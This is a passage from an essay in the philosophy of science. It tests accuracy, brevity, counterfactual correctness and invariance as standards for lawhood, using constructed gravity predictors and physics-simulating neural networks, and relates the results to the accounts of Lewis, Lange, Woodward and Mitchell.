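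### Four predictors that each fail one test

Each of these experiments involves at most three of the four standards. Constructing predictors by hand is an easier way to check whether any standard follows from the other three, and the toy programs provide most of the parts.

A program can be accurate, brief and invariant and still give wrong answers about cases that never occur. Suppose that no planet in a universe ever goes beyond radius 2, and that a program follows law C from the section on accuracy, which departs from inverse-square attraction only beyond that radius. The program is right about every planet. It is only one clause longer than the force program, treats all directions alike and conserves energy. But if a planet had started beyond radius 2, the program would get its acceleration wrong.

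A predictor can also do well on everything except brevity. A program that uses the patchwork of straight-line segments described earlier needs about 9,200 segments to stay within 10⁻⁸ of the true force between radius 0.5 and radius 2. At 60 bits each, the segments take about 550,000 bits, compared with about 700 for the whole force program. Within that range, the program is right about any orbit, whether or not it actually occurs, and because its force depends only on distance, it conserves energy and has no preferred direction.

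The spring with a 1% sideways error fails only the invariance test. Its formula is short and its force is within a 2% tolerance at every possible position, but a body circling under this force steadily gains energy.

The softened gravity that Wang and colleagues use in their three-body simulations can illustrate the remaining case. They replace r with √(r² + ε²) in the formula for the energy, which prevents enormous forces when two bodies nearly collide. Suppose the true law has no softening and a program uses ε = 0.01. At radius 1, the program's force is only 0.015% too weak, but at radius 0.01 it is about a third of the true force. A single comet that grazes the star violates the program's rule, which is supposed to have no exceptions, but correcting the error takes few bits in a long record. The program still conserves energy, and it gives correct answers about hypothetical orbits that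 stay well away from the star.

| Predictor | Accurate in every actual case | Short description | Right in unrealised cases | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-square force with a different rule beyond radius 2 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Force from 9,200 segments | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Spring with a 1% sideways error | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail: gains energy |
| Softened gravity, with one grazing comet | Fail | Pass | Pass, away from the star | Pass |
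| Water network with no fixed rule for gravity | Pass on familiar cases | Not measured | Fail | Pass: energy stays nearly constant |
| Cavity network with an unrestricted energy | Pass on short runs | Not measured | Pass | Fail: diverges |

For any two standards, one of the first four rows passes the first and fails the second, though some of these passes depend on the tolerance or on which unrealised cases the researcher tries. If a predictor were exactly right in every case that the law allows, it would also be right in every actual case and would share the law's symmetries. The function it computes would have the law's short description, if the law has one. The reverse does not hold, since the program with a different rule beyond radius 2 is exactly right in every actual case but wrong about a possible one. The test on unrealised cases is therefore the most demanding of the four in principle,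 but nobody can run it in full.

### Which standard is basic

Someone who accepts every verdict in the table can still ask which standard explains the others. Followers of Lewis start with compression, because they think counterfactuals and symmetries both depend on the best summary of what happens. In his review of Lange's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ned Hall connects this view with the idea that people understand a range of phenomena when they can organise it efficiently. On this view, laws are the truths that make such organisation possible, and they need no special kind of necessity.

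Dewar and Weatherall (2026), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, object that such laws would make experiments pointless. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current turns a compass needle placed parallel to the wire. Earlier experimenters had at most tried the needle at right angles to the wire, where it does not turn. Dewar and Weatherall argue that the best summary of what happens in one region gives no reason to expect any particular result in a situation that has never occurred there. Humeans reply that the new experiment is also one of the facts to summarise, which is true but does not explain why anyone should have trusted the summary before the experiment.

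The objection partly applies to networks, since the rules with G and |G| summarise a record of attractive gravity equally well and are almost the same length. But this is only one case, and shorter rules might still predict better overall. Compression would be a good guide if, among networks with equal training error, those with shorter descriptions usually made better predictions for starting positions and masses missing from the training data.

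Lange's account starts with facts about what would have happened. He told Richard Marshall in an interview that such facts are not exotic, because people discover them as they discover other facts, by reasoning beyond their observations. Hall doubts that the laws are as stable as Lange needs. In some conversations, "If Jesus had walked on water, there would have been a miracle" seems true, even though the supposition is consistent with the laws, since the water molecules could have held him up by an incredible coincidence. Lange's definition requires the laws to hold in every context, and they do not if people may suppose a breach of them here. The objection matters less for testing networks, because a researcher who uses a simulator decides explicitly what to hold fixed.

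Lange denies that lawhood is a matter of degree, so all-or-nothing results would favour his standard as a guide. For example, networks that coped with a few unfamiliar starting conditions would nearly always cope with the rest. In the three-body tests, each symplectic network followed reversed gravity either at all three strengths tested or at none, but this gives his standard little support because the factored network's success was built into its design. When Wang and colleagues changed parameters smoothly, every network's error rose gradually.

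Woodward's account suits gradual change better because it treats invariance as basic and as a matter of degree. *Physical Modality, Laws and Counterfactuals* (Woodward 2017) presents this view as an alternative both to accounts that rely on special metaphysical relations and to best-systems accounts. Applying it to a network would mean reporting the range of changes over which the network's rule holds. This range may be hard to state in terms of the parameter that changes. In the October follow-up, raising the particles' charge from its training value of 1 to 1.5, 2 or 2.5 gave nearly the same error each time, about 0.45. The researchers attribute the error to the states the particles passed through, not to the size of the change in charge.

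Lange argues against ranking laws and accidents by how wide this range is, because an accident like the one about the copper wires can still hold under a supposition where a law would not. Networks are similarly uneven. The factored three-body network did better than the others with new values of G but not with new masses. The factored water model was almost perfect at a new strength of gravity, but its error was 0.75 when the researchers changed the exponent in the pressure law from 2 to 1.7. A single graded score would be a good guide if networks that handled a wide range of one kind of change also tended to handle a wide range of others.

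A pluralist would report all four results separately. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell takes a similar approach to biology. As Woodward describes her view, a biological generalisation can count as a law if it serves the purposes of one, even if it has exceptions. For networks, reporting the results separately seems most sensible at present, because the four constructed predictors show that passing three tests does not guarantee passing the fourth.

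But those predictors were designed to pass some tests and fail others, and most of the networks that Wang and colleagues tested had the decisive structures built in. Ordinary training might produce such mixed results only rarely. Training a few hundred networks without built-in physics on the same orbits, varying their size and data, and scoring each on all four tests would show how often this happens. If the tests ranked the networks in nearly the same order, one test would usually be enough in practice, and the pluralist's profile would add little.
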